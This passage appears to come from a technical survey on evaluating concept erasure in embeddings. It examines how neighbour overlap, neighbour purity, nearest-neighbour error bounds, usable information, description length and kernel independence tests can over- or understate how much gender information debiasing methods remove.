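A defender of neighbour overlap could reply that the digit-reversal example does not matter in practice. People use vectors for search, clustering and classification, and few of them will discover a hidden rule that restores the original order. On this view, $A_k$ measures usable structure, and information that nobody can use can be treated as lost.

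The reply is convincing for applications that rely on distances. A search engine that returns the nearest vectors would be useless after digit reversal, even though all 13.3 bits survive. If the vectors will be used for nearest-neighbour search with a fixed distance measure and lists of 10 results, $A_{10}$ comes close to measuring what matters for that use.

Neighbour overlap is a less convincing measure of retained information for classifiers, because which information is usable depends on who is using it and how. A linear model can easily use both the stretched coordinate and the tiny gender coordinate, but $A_k$ falls sharply in the stretched example and stays at 1 when the eraser deletes the tiny coordinate.

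In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), Chan, Chen and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The training reorganised local neighbourhoods, but linear classifiers fitted to one model's vectors still worked on the other's. They then trained both models in each of four such pairs to produce text embeddings, using the same procedure. The scores within each pair differed by less than 0.7 points on all three benchmarks, even though some local differences remained. The benchmark results are indirect evidence because they come after further training, but the transfer of linear classifiers is close to the stretched example.

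Even if scrambled information doesn't count as retained, scrambling a concept doesn't show that it has been removed. A user who wants to keep profession information needs it in a convenient form, but someone trying to recover gender may be willing to make the effort to unscramble it and may know how the eraser works. Low overlap can therefore make information less useful to the user without protecting against recovery.

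Mutual information is the same for both people, because applying a reversible map to the vectors doesn't change it. Simai and colleagues point out that HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, can change. If the kernel is fixed and we multiply $z$ by smaller and smaller positive numbers, HSIC between $x$ and $z$ approaches zero while their mutual information stays the same. They use this to criticise Obliviator, which relies on HSIC to keep information. Uniform shrinking doesn't affect $A_k$, but $A_k$ has the same basic limitation because it depends on the geometry of the vectors as well as their content.

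Their alternative is to measure how well a decoder can rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the concept label. A flexible enough decoder could undo stretching and perhaps some scrambling, but the reconstruction error still barely changes when a very small feature is lost. If the coordinate with values ±0.01 holds useful information and the eraser deletes it, the squared error rises by only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, about a millionth of the total variance.

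Simai and colleagues' theory makes this limitation explicit. Let $U$ be all the content of $x$ other than the concept, and $\hat U$ the version recovered from the reconstruction. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U-\hat U\|^2 \le L^2\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the squared reconstruction error and $L$ limits how much an error in $x$ can grow when we recover $U$ from it. If the underlying feature is ±1 and the vector stores it as ±0.01, $L$ is at least 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is then at least 1, which is the error we would make by always guessing zero for that feature. A tiny reconstruction error is thus compatible with losing the feature entirely. A labelled control concept would detect the loss, provided somebody had thought to choose it.

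### Recent tests outside concept erasure

Studies of other problems have found strong links between neighbour overlap and performance. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, used the overlap between an image model and a language model to predict how well the pair could match pictures with captions after more training. Over 72 pairs, the correlation between overlap and matching accuracy was 0.84 at $k = 10$. They also merged image classifiers by combining their weights. Over 392 merges, the correlation between the models' overlap and the quality of the merge was 0.67.

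Their full method multiplies overlap by an estimate of how far the two types of training allow models to agree. This raised the correlations to about 0.9 for matching pictures with captions and 0.70 for merging. CKA, a measure of global similarity, reached only 0.63 to 0.68 for matching and 0.25 for merging. The results are good evidence that local neighbours help predict whether models will work together. They don't isolate the effect of overlap, because stronger models may both agree more with each other and perform better. The comparisons are also between different models, whereas an erasure study compares one set of vectors with an altered copy of itself.

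Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, tested 25 text-embedding models on paired texts, such as sentences and their translations. For each model, they measured how closely the neighbours of one text matched those of its partner, then compared this overlap with benchmark scores across the models. The table gives Spearman correlations for models used without special prompts.

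| Task | Correlation between overlap and performance |
|---|---|
| Matching translations (10 language pairs) | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Science questions and answers | 0.89 |
| Web questions and answers (13 languages) | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Documents and summaries | 0.64 |
| Contradicting sentence pairs (4 languages) | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The last row is the most relevant to erasure. The benchmark for contradicting sentences gives models higher scores for placing them far apart, so giving them the same neighbours doesn't help. The other tasks require a model to find or recognise a matching text, so similar neighbourhoods are useful. Myntti and colleagues note that their results are correlational and don't show that increasing overlap would improve a model.

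An eraser with high neighbour overlap is therefore a reasonable choice for a search system that needs related texts to stay close together. For a classifier that depends on one small distinction, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, accuracy on that distinction before and after erasure is a better guide than overlap.

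## What neighbours' labels reveal about the erased concept

An eraser that leaves every word with its old neighbours gets a perfect alignment score. But if most neighbours of "nurse" were female-biased before erasure and the same words surround it afterwards, anyone can guess from them that "nurse" was female-biased too. The alignment score measures retention by checking whether a word keeps the same neighbours, but leakage depends on whether those neighbours share the word's concept label.

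Neighbour purity measures this directly. It is the average share of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours that carry its own label:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\{j \in N_k(z_i) : a_j = a_i\}|}{k}.$$

If the labels are unrelated to the vectors, purity averages about 0.5 for two equal groups and $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ for a 70/30 split.

In the six-word example, 7 of the 12 neighbours shared the word's gender before erasure, a purity of 0.58. After erasure, only 2 of 12 did, a purity of 0.17. Chance is 0.40, because two of the other five words share each word's gender. With only six words, a purity this far below chance could be luck, but in a large dataset it would be evidence of leakage, just as probe accuracy well below chance is.

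### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used neighbours and their labels to argue that two well-known methods mostly hide gender bias in word vectors instead of removing it. Hard-Debias (2016) deletes a single gender direction from trained word2vec vectors, except those for words gendered by definition, such as "mother". GN-GloVe (2018) trains new GloVe vectors and pushes gender information into the last coordinate, which users can drop.

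Gonen and Goldberg set aside the words that are gendered by definition and measured each remaining word's bias by its position along the he–she direction in vectors without debiasing. They then ran several tests:

- They grouped the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that never sees the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched gender.
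- They trained an SVM with a nonlinear kernel on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.
- For each word, they computed the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased or female-biased, and correlated this "bias-by-neighbours" with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.

| Test | Hard-Debias, before | Hard-Debias, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
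|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Bias-by-neighbours correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also tested whether male and female names were still closer to stereotypical words, such as those for careers and families. All three associations remained statistically significant in both sets of vectors, although one was only just significant (p = 0.047).

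The clustering and SVM results come from the most biased words, which are the easiest to sort, so they overstate how well these methods could recover gender from a typical word. But the correlations also remained high for the professions, which come from an earlier list that doesn't select for extreme bias.

Clustering and the SVM rank the two methods differently by how much gender information they removed. GN-GloVe's clusters match gender less well than Hard-Debias's, but the SVM recovers gender from GN-GloVe almost as accurately as from ordinary GloVe. K-means finds the split that best explains the distances between words, and a classifier can still predict gender easily when gender is no longer that split.

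Gonen and Goldberg explain that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were, so the "spatial geometry stays largely the same". "Nurse" moves away from explicitly female words but remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which share its stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg took the unchanged neighbourhoods as evidence that the bias had survived, but the same neighbourhoods would have given the eraser a high alignment score, which counts in its favour.

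### The same tests on later erasers

Deleting more directions weakens the clusters. *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) repeated the clustering test with its own method of deleting directions, and the clusters' match with gender fell to 95.9% after two projections, 87.4% after four and 74.3% after six.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated most of the tests after 35 rounds of INLP. The associations with names were no longer significant, and the type of SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used scored no better than chance. The V-measure between clusters and gender, which compares the information they share with the most they could share, fell from 100% to 0.31%. V-measures can't be compared directly with Gonen and Goldberg's accuracies. For two equal clusters, a V-measure of 0.31% corresponds to about 53% accuracy, and 92.5% accuracy corresponds to a V-measure of about 62%.

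INLP had removed gender according to the clustering and SVM tests, but the neural network mentioned earlier still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. The bias-by-neighbours correlation for professions, based on each profession's 100 nearest neighbours, only fell from 0.852 to 0.734. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports that this correlation fell to 0.598 with the nonlinear eraser IGBP.

Results for R-LACE show even more clearly why clusters are unreliable evidence of erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues found that deleting just one direction with R-LACE made the V-measure drop sharply. But in the GloVe comparison by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a neural probe still predicted gender with 95.5% accuracy after R-LACE.

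The bias-by-neighbours correlation that remains after erasure is harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that if words about science were originally male-biased, "chemist" will still count as male-biased because it is close to other science words. An eraser that keeps professions near related topics will therefore keep some of the correlation.

This is still leakage if the aim is to make the vectors independent of gender, because the position of "chemist" makes one gender label more likely than the other. The correlation may overstate the failure, however, if the aim is to remove only what gender itself contributes to the vector.

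### Unchanged neighbours keep their labels

A simple inequality connects overlap with leakage. Suppose word $i$ keeps a share $\alpha_i$ of its $k$ neighbours, and a share $p_i$ of its original neighbours had its own label. Only a share $1-p_i$ had a different label. Even if the word kept all of those, at least $\alpha_i - (1-p_i)$ of its neighbours after erasure must be old ones with its own label. New neighbours can add to this share but can't reduce it. Averaging over all words, with $p$ as the purity before erasure, gives

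$$P_k(\text{after}) \;\ge\; A_k + p - 1.$$

The same argument applied to neighbours with other labels gives an upper limit of $p + 1 - A_k$. Purity therefore can't change by more than the share of neighbours that the eraser replaced. In the six-word example, the lower limit is $7/12 + 7/12 - 1 = 2/12$, which equals the purity after erasure, so no stronger general bound is possible.

If an eraser has an alignment score of 0.90 on data with a purity of 0.95, purity after erasure is at least 0.85. This means that on average at most 15% of a word's neighbours have the wrong label. A majority vote of the neighbours can fail only for words where at least half of them have the wrong label. If this were true of more than 30% of words, the average would exceed 15%, so the vote is right for at least 70% of words.

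This vote is a nearest-neighbour probe that leaves out each word's own label. Anyone with labels for the other words could run it without training a model. The 70% is a worst case, in which the wrong labels are concentrated on some words, with just enough on each to make the vote fail. If every word had a purity of 0.85, the vote would always be right.

We can also use the inequality in the other direction. If a balanced binary concept is fully independent of the erased vectors, purity should be close to 0.5, so

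$$A_k \;\le\; 1.5 - p,$$

apart from sampling error.

| Purity before erasure | Highest alignment score after full removal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |

A perfect alignment score is therefore the wrong target for any concept that helped to organise the neighbourhoods. If the original purity was 0.95, an alignment score of 0.90 would prove that the eraser had failed, even if a neural probe's accuracy was 50%. Of two erasers, the one with more overlap may have kept more of the meaning, more of the concept, or both.

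The usual choice of $k = n/2$ makes this worse. Suppose men and women form two well-separated groups of equal size, so each person's nearest $n/2$ neighbours are their own group. Once an eraser removes gender completely, about half of each person's neighbours belong to their own group, and all of those were neighbours before. The alignment score is then about 0.50 for every such eraser, including one that outputs random noise. At $k = 10$, a good eraser could keep five old neighbours and score 0.50, while random noise would score almost zero.

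The inequality also applies to the published GloVe results. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report an alignment score of 0.93 for R-LACE, so purity in neighbourhoods of half the data can't have changed by more than 7 points. For INLP, which scores 0.85, the limit is 15 points. KRaM's score of 0.65 allows a change of 35 points, which could lower an original purity of up to 0.85 to 0.5. Computing purity from the same neighbour lists would show how much of the difference in overlap came from removing gender.

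### Purity near chance

The inequality doesn't help if neighbours didn't tend to share a gender before erasure. Purity is then 0.5 from the start, and it can stay at 0.5, with an alignment score of 1, whether or not the eraser removed anything. In the earlier example with a gender coordinate of ±0.01, purity is about 0.5 before erasure, even though a linear rule identifies gender perfectly. Purity near chance is therefore only weak evidence of removal, although high purity is evidence of leakage.

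Statisticians have studied how weak purity is, because it is also the basis of a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. This nearest-neighbour test, which Schilling and Henze developed in the 1980s, pools the two samples and computes the share of each point's neighbours that come from the same sample as the point. *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016) explains that samples from the same distribution mix well, so a point's neighbours often come from the other sample. For erasure, the two samples are the erased vectors of male-biased and female-biased words.

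As with HSIC, shuffling the labels shows what purity values to expect by chance. For two equal groups and a $k$ much smaller than $n$, the standard deviation of purity under shuffling is at most about $1/\sqrt{2nk}$. With 4,500 words and $k = 10$, this bound is 0.0033, so a purity of 0.51 would be about three standard deviations above chance. As with any probe, the test words must not have been used to fit the eraser.

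With enough data, the test detects any difference between the groups. Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, proves that the share of links from one group to the other approaches a fixed limit as the sample grows, provided that $k$ becomes a vanishing fraction of it. For two equal groups with densities $f$ and $g$, this means that purity approaches

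$$1 - \int \frac{f(x)\,g(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx,$$

which is 0.5 only if the two distributions are the same. A neighbourhood of $k = n/2$ doesn't meet the condition.

"Enough data" can be an impossible amount. In the example with the tiny gender coordinate, the formula gives a purity of 1 because words that are close enough together must agree on that coordinate too, but in 101 dimensions, neighbours would be that close only with more than $10^{100}$ words.

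Small differences take a lot of data to detect, even in low dimensions. Kanekar shows that with six dimensions or fewer, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the sample size. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a good test based on the known form of the distributions. In higher dimensions, some small differences make the groups mix more than they would by chance. A test for high purity alone will miss these, so Kanekar recommends checking for purity both above and below the chance level.

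### When one group is more spread out

Purity can also be exactly at chance when the groups are easy to tell apart. Sarkar, Biswas and Ghosh (2018), in *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests*, explain how this happens when one group varies more than the other. Suppose the erased vectors have 300 independent coordinates and both groups have the same average. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 for female-biased words and 1.2 for male-biased ones. The average squared distances between words are then:

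- 600 between two female-biased words
- 732 between a female-biased and a male-biased word
- 864 between two male-biased words

In this many dimensions, most distances are close to these averages. Almost all of the ten nearest neighbours of any word are therefore female-biased, even if the word itself is male-biased. Purity is nearly 1 for female-biased words and nearly 0 for male-biased ones, so the average is about 0.5. A majority vote among the neighbours labels every word female-biased and is right half the time. Yet a rule that uses only the vector's length would be about 99% accurate.

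LEACE can leave this pattern behind because it equalises only the averages. Sarkar and colleagues simulated a similar case with 250 dimensions and 20 points in each group. As the difference in spread grew, the test's chance of detecting it fell to zero.

Reporting purity separately for each group would expose the problem. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a modified test, proposed by Mondal and colleagues in 2015, that compares each group's purity with its expected value. The test uses absolute or squared differences, so a high value in one group can't cancel a low value in the other.

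This doesn't help when all the distances are alike. In another of Sarkar and colleagues' examples, one group has a variance of 1 in the first half of the coordinates and 2 in the rest, and the other group has the reverse. The variance of every coordinate differs between the groups, but the total variance is the same, so distances within and between groups all approach the same value as the number of dimensions grows. The nearest-neighbour test performed poorly here with ordinary distances and very well with a distance that transforms each coordinate's difference before summing.

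### From neighbours' errors to the best possible probe

Apart from sampling error, a nearest-neighbour vote can't be more accurate than the best possible probe, so its accuracy gives a lower limit on leakage. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that the nearest neighbour's error also gives an upper limit on leakage, which a claim of erasure would need.

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a word with vector $x$ is male-biased. The best possible predictor guesses the likelier label and is wrong with probability $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is so close that it has the same $\eta$, so its label differs from the word's with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Averaging over all words, the limiting error $R_{NN}$ of the nearest-neighbour rule and the error $R^*$ of the best predictor satisfy

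$$R_{NN} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)] \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

Cover and Hart needed conditions on the distribution, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two short proofs that the result holds for every distribution of vectors and labels. Solving for the best error gives

$$R^* \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R_{NN}}\right).$$

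If the nearest neighbour has the wrong label exactly half the time, no predictor can beat 50% accuracy. This limit rises quickly as the nearest-neighbour error falls. An error of 48% allows a best accuracy of up to 60%, and an error of 40% allows up to 72%.

*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses this bound to study website fingerprinting, where an observer tries to infer which sites someone visits. The aim there, as in erasure, is to limit what any classifier could learn, including ones nobody has tried.

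Using more neighbours makes the vote more stable but doesn't necessarily give a better bound. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) gives a formula for two classes and more than two neighbours, which divides the vote's error by $1 + \sqrt{1/k}$. With $k = 10$, even if the vote is wrong half the time, the formula shows only that the best possible accuracy is at most 62%.

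More seriously, these bounds hold only in the limit of infinite data. With the tiny gender coordinate, the nearest neighbour in any realistic sample has the wrong label about half the time. The formula would then give 50% as the highest possible accuracy, although a linear probe can reach 100%. The bound is least reliable when leakage is hardest to detect from neighbours' labels.

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, measured how much data such estimates need by running 2,500 simulations per scenario on synthetic data with known best errors. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate overall. It needed at least 1,000 examples per class to keep 95% of its estimates within a 5-point range, and 2,500 per class with only four features. Other estimators did better as features were added, but they never reached the target.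 GloVe vectors have 300 coordinates, and the language-model vectors in the erasure experiments have many more, so a nearest-neighbour error of 50% can't certify that a concept has been erased.

### Pushing biased neighbours apart

Some methods are designed to change biased neighbourhoods directly. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) proposed RAN-Debias in response to Gonen and Goldberg. They compute the "indirect bias" of each pair of words, which is the fraction of their similarity that disappears when the gender direction is deleted. For example, if the similarity falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the indirect bias is 0.1.

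RAN-Debias then finds a new vector $w_d$ for each word $w$ by minimising

$$\tfrac18 F_r + \tfrac68 F_a + \tfrac18 F_n.$$

To compute the repulsion term $F_r$, RAN-Debias takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours in the original embedding, keeps those whose indirect bias exceeds 0.05, and averages the absolute cosine similarity between them and the word's debiased vector $w_d$. The attraction term $F_a$ penalises moving away from the original vector, and the neutralisation term $F_n$ penalises any remaining component along the gender direction. RAN-Debias uses dictionary definitions to identify words that are gendered by meaning and does not change their vectors.

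In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, "mother" was the 27th nearest neighbour of "nurse" and "housekeeper" the 29th. RAN-Debias moved them to 144th and 152nd, while "nurses" and "midwife" stayed first and second. At $k = 50$, the alignment score would count the loss of "mother" and "housekeeper" as damage, although the method was meant to remove them.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues measured the overall effect with GIPE, a weighted average of the share of each word's neighbours that have high indirect bias. They also tested the vectors on coreference resolution, which here means deciding which person a pronoun refers to. The gap in the table is the difference in score, in points, between sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs and sentences that go against them. GP-GloVe is another debiased version of GloVe, from 2019.

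| Vectors | GIPE (threshold 0.05) | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.038 | 30.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.052 | 20.5 |
| GP-GloVe | 0.048 | 18.8 |
| Hard-Debias | 0.015 | 15.7 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.006 | 0.4 |

RAN-Debias almost eliminated the gap between stereotypical sentences and the others. The score on stereotypical sentences fell from 76.2 to 61.4 and the score on the others rose from 46.0 to 61.8, so the average barely changed. The score on a general coreference benchmark fell by only 0.3 points, and scores on six tests of word meaning each changed by less than one point.

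The GIPE result is weaker evidence, because GIPE counts almost the same neighbours that the repulsion term pushes away. Without that term, GIPE was 0.015, the same as for Hard-Debias, so repulsion accounts for the improvement. But GN-GloVe and GP-GloVe have higher GIPE and smaller stereotype gaps than ordinary GloVe, so a lower GIPE doesn't reliably mean less bias in use.

Indirect bias is also defined using a single gender direction, an approach that Gonen and Goldberg had criticised. They found that stereotyped words still clustered after Hard-Debias had deleted such a direction. The remaining similarity between those words doesn't count as indirect bias, so RAN-Debias isn't designed to push them apart. Training a new classifier to predict each word's original bias from its RAN-Debias vector, as Gonen and Goldberg did for the earlier methods, would show how much gender information remains.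 Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues don't report such a test.

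## What evidence could support a claim of erasure

A new classifier could prove that gender information remains in the RAN-Debias vectors, but if it failed to find any, we would again have only one probe's accuracy as evidence. Researchers can strengthen the case for erasure by using a more sensitive score than accuracy, testing for statistical dependence without a probe, or choosing an erasure method backed by a theorem.

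### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Most probes output a probability for each label. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest one, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves. If a probe gives probability $q(a_i \mid z_i)$ to the correct label of word $i$, its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(a_i \mid z_i)$. The best constant prediction gives each label its share of the data and has a cross-entropy of $H(A)$, which is 1 bit for two balanced classes. The probe's gain over that prediction is

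$$G = H(A) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(a_i \mid z_i).$$

On new data, the expected gain can't exceed $I(Z;A)$, so a gain clearly above zero proves leakage. The gain can reveal leaks that accuracy misses, such as the 0.08 bits in the dataset where 70% of people had the same label.

A gain of zero or less proves little, because the probe may be overconfident. Suppose a probe is right 55% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its cross-entropy is 3.0 bits, much worse than guessing. If we lower its confidence to 55%, the cross-entropy falls to 0.993 bits and the gain becomes 0.007 bits. Researchers should therefore adjust a probe's confidence on separate validation data before measuring the gain, and report enough decimal places to show small gains. On balanced classes, a probe that is 52% accurate and equally confident about every word gains only 0.0012 bits, which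 many tables would round to zero.

The gain describes one trained probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a similar quantity for the best predictor in a whole family $\mathcal V$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to A) = \inf_{b}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 b(A)\big] - \inf_{\eta\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \eta(A \mid Z)\big].$$

Here $b$ is a constant prediction. Usable information is zero exactly when the vectors are guarded against $\mathcal V$ in the loss sense, with cross-entropy as the loss. In the four-corner example, it is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for a family that can also multiply the two coordinates. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

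With a smaller family, usable information can be zero even though the vectors determine the concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for attributes stored in a highly nonlinear form. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain as much information as the plain text, although ordinary language-processing models can use almost none of it until somebody decrypts them. An "eraser" that encrypted every vector could therefore pass a test with any realistic set of probes, even though anyone with the key could recover everything.

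Xu and colleagues also tested representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. On three datasets common in fairness research, networks from that family mostly failed to recover the attribute, but networks from other families recovered more of it. A report of zero usable information should therefore name the family of networks tested.

Limiting the family lets us bound the estimation error. Xu and colleagues' bound has one term that grows with the family's complexity and another that depends on the sample size and how extreme the predictions can be. With 100,000 examples and predicted probabilities between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is 0.11 bits at 95% confidence. A leak of 0.11 bits can allow about 70% accuracy, so the bound is much too loose to certify erasure.

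### Description length

Two leaks may allow the same final accuracy even though one takes far more labelled data to exploit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. A sender knows the vectors and their labels, and a receiver knows only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$ and there are $K$ possible labels, the total length in bits is

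$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(a_j \mid z_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, suppose two leaks would each eventually let a probe predict 100,000 balanced labels with 92% accuracy, at about 0.4 bits per label. The probe needs 1,000 examples to learn the first leak and 50,000 to learn the second. The description lengths are then about 41,000 and 70,000 bits, compared with 100,000 bits if the sender ignores the vectors. A probe trained on the full dataset would be equally accurate in both cases.

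Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared predicting parts of speech with a control task in which each word had a randomly assigned tag that a probe could only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a longer description length, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but their description length was never shorter.

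If the labels' description length is clearly below that of a code that ignores the vectors, this proves that the vectors still contain information about the concept. Voita and Titov note that the expected saving can't exceed the mutual information between the vectors and the labels. A long description is weaker evidence of erasure, because it may reflect a poor probe or too little data.

### When accuracy and description length disagree

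Saillenfest and Lemberger report both measures for gender in Bias in Bios and interpret a longer description as more effective erasure. They computed description length on 100,000 biographies. Always predicting the overall gender shares would give a description length of about 99.6 kbits.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 2.7 kbits |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 15.7 kbits |
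| Standard LEOPARD, 500 dimensions | 93.4% | 112.0 kbits |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 kbits |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 kbits |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 kbits |
| No vectors, constant prediction | 53.5% | 99.6 kbits |

Cascaded LEOPARD appears to remove more gender information than FaRM when judged by probing accuracy, but less when judged by description length. KRaM falls between them on both measures, so the order of the three erasers on one measure is reversed on the other.

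The last row helps explain why. FaRM's 236.9 kbits amount to 2.4 bits per label, more than twice as many as a probe would need if it ignored the vectors. Erasure cannot make a label harder to predict than it is without the vectors, so the excess must come from the probe. The probe was probably overconfident after training on the small early blocks. It has more chances to fit noise in FaRM's vectors, which span 759 dimensions, than in those of cascaded LEOPARD, which span 50.

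The GloVe results fit this explanation. When standard LEOPARD goes from 50 dimensions to 25, gender accuracy falls from 54.1% to 51.1%, consistent with stronger erasure. But the description length also falls, from 28.3 to 19.3 kbits, which would suggest weaker erasure.

A representation can have a description length above that of the constant code and still clearly leak the concept. Standard LEOPARD with 500 dimensions has a description length of 112.0 kbits, yet a probe identifies gender with 93.4% accuracy. This may be partly because the accuracy probe was trained on about 260,000 biographies. On DIAL, LEACE has a description length of 190.0 kbits for about 160,000 balanced tweets, and a probe still predicts race with 84.5% accuracy.

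For comparing FaRM with cascaded LEOPARD, accuracy is better evidence than description length. The test set contains about 100,000 biographies, so FaRM's 5.3 points above chance can't be sampling error, and a long description length doesn't change the fact that the probe found a leak. This doesn't prove that LEOPARD leaks less than FaRM to every probe, because LEOPARD's 54.1% comes from a small neural network and a stronger one might find more.

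A small change to the code would make description lengths easier to interpret. Before each block, the sender could use one bit to indicate whether the block is coded with the probe or the constant prediction. Overconfident early probes would then add almost nothing to the total, and no description could exceed the constant code by more than a few bits, but any substantial reduction in length would still be visible.

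### Testing for independence

Two kernel measures, MMD and HSIC, compare distributions without training a probe. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the measure that LEOPARD minimises. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the erased vectors of two random male-biased words and $v$ and $v'$ those of two random female-biased words. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)],$$

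where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The converse depends on the kernel. With the ordinary dot product, MMD is just the distance between the groups' average vectors, so it is zero in the four-corner example even though the corners reveal gender. The Gaussian kernel, $k(u,v) = \exp(-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, also responds to differences in spread, shape and every other feature of the distributions. A sum of Gaussian bumps can approximate any continuous function, and if two distributions differ, some such function has different averages under them. MMD is then above zero. For the four corners,

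$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \big(1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}\big)^2,$$

which is positive for every width $\sigma$.

HSIC generalises this to concepts with many values or a continuous scale. As Akbari and colleagues explain, it looks for a function of the vector and a function of the concept that vary together, and adds up the squared strengths of all such relationships. Its usual estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

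where $K$ and $L$ contain the similarities between all pairs of vectors and all pairs of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. For two equally common classes, with a label similarity of 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, the population value of HSIC is simply $\mathrm{MMD}^2/8$. The choice between the two measures therefore matters little for binary gender.

The size of either measure is hard to interpret. In the four-corner example, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.75 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.0004 for $\sigma = 10$, but the best possible accuracy is 100% in both cases. Simai and colleagues report that their eraser reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment, after allowing for sampling error. This is good evidence that the eraser greatly reduced the dependence that their kernel measures, but it doesn't limit what the best probe could recover.

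A non-significant test does not prove independence. The erased DIAL vectors passed every test with 1,000 tweets but failed many with 5,000, because larger samples can reveal smaller leaks. Suppose the vectors reveal the gender of one person in 10,000 and nothing about anyone else. About 61% of samples of 5,000 people would include none of the people whose gender is revealed, so no test could detect the leak from those samples.

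Kernel tests also favour smooth patterns and have low sensitivity to patterns that change over very short distances. In the digit-reversal example, the concept depended on the fourth decimal place, and a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width would average over thousands of such changes. Akbari and colleagues explain that the preference for smoothness is unavoidable, because with unrestricted functions we could find an apparent relationship in any finite sample, even between independent variables.

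Using several kernel widths makes the test more sensitive to both broad and local differences. LEOPARD's training objective already combines five widths, from an eighth of the average distance between vectors to twice that distance. A test with the same widths would mostly measure what the eraser was trained to optimise, so researchers should add other widths and run the test on data not used in training.

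### What the formal guarantees cover

A theorem can cover predictors that nobody has tried, but only if the erased vectors meet its conditions.

LEACE has the clearest guarantee. It shows that equal class averages protect against every linear predictor with a convex loss. Equal averages are also necessary for this protection. Suppose the averages of two balanced classes differ by a nonzero vector $\delta$, and take a logistic probe whose score is $\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot(z-m)$, with $m$ halfway between the averages. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the probe gives every example a probability of 50%, and the derivative of its average loss with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $-\|\delta\|^2/4$. A small positive $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a lower loss than guessing 50%.

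The theorem covers neither nonlinear probes nor populations in which the averages differ.

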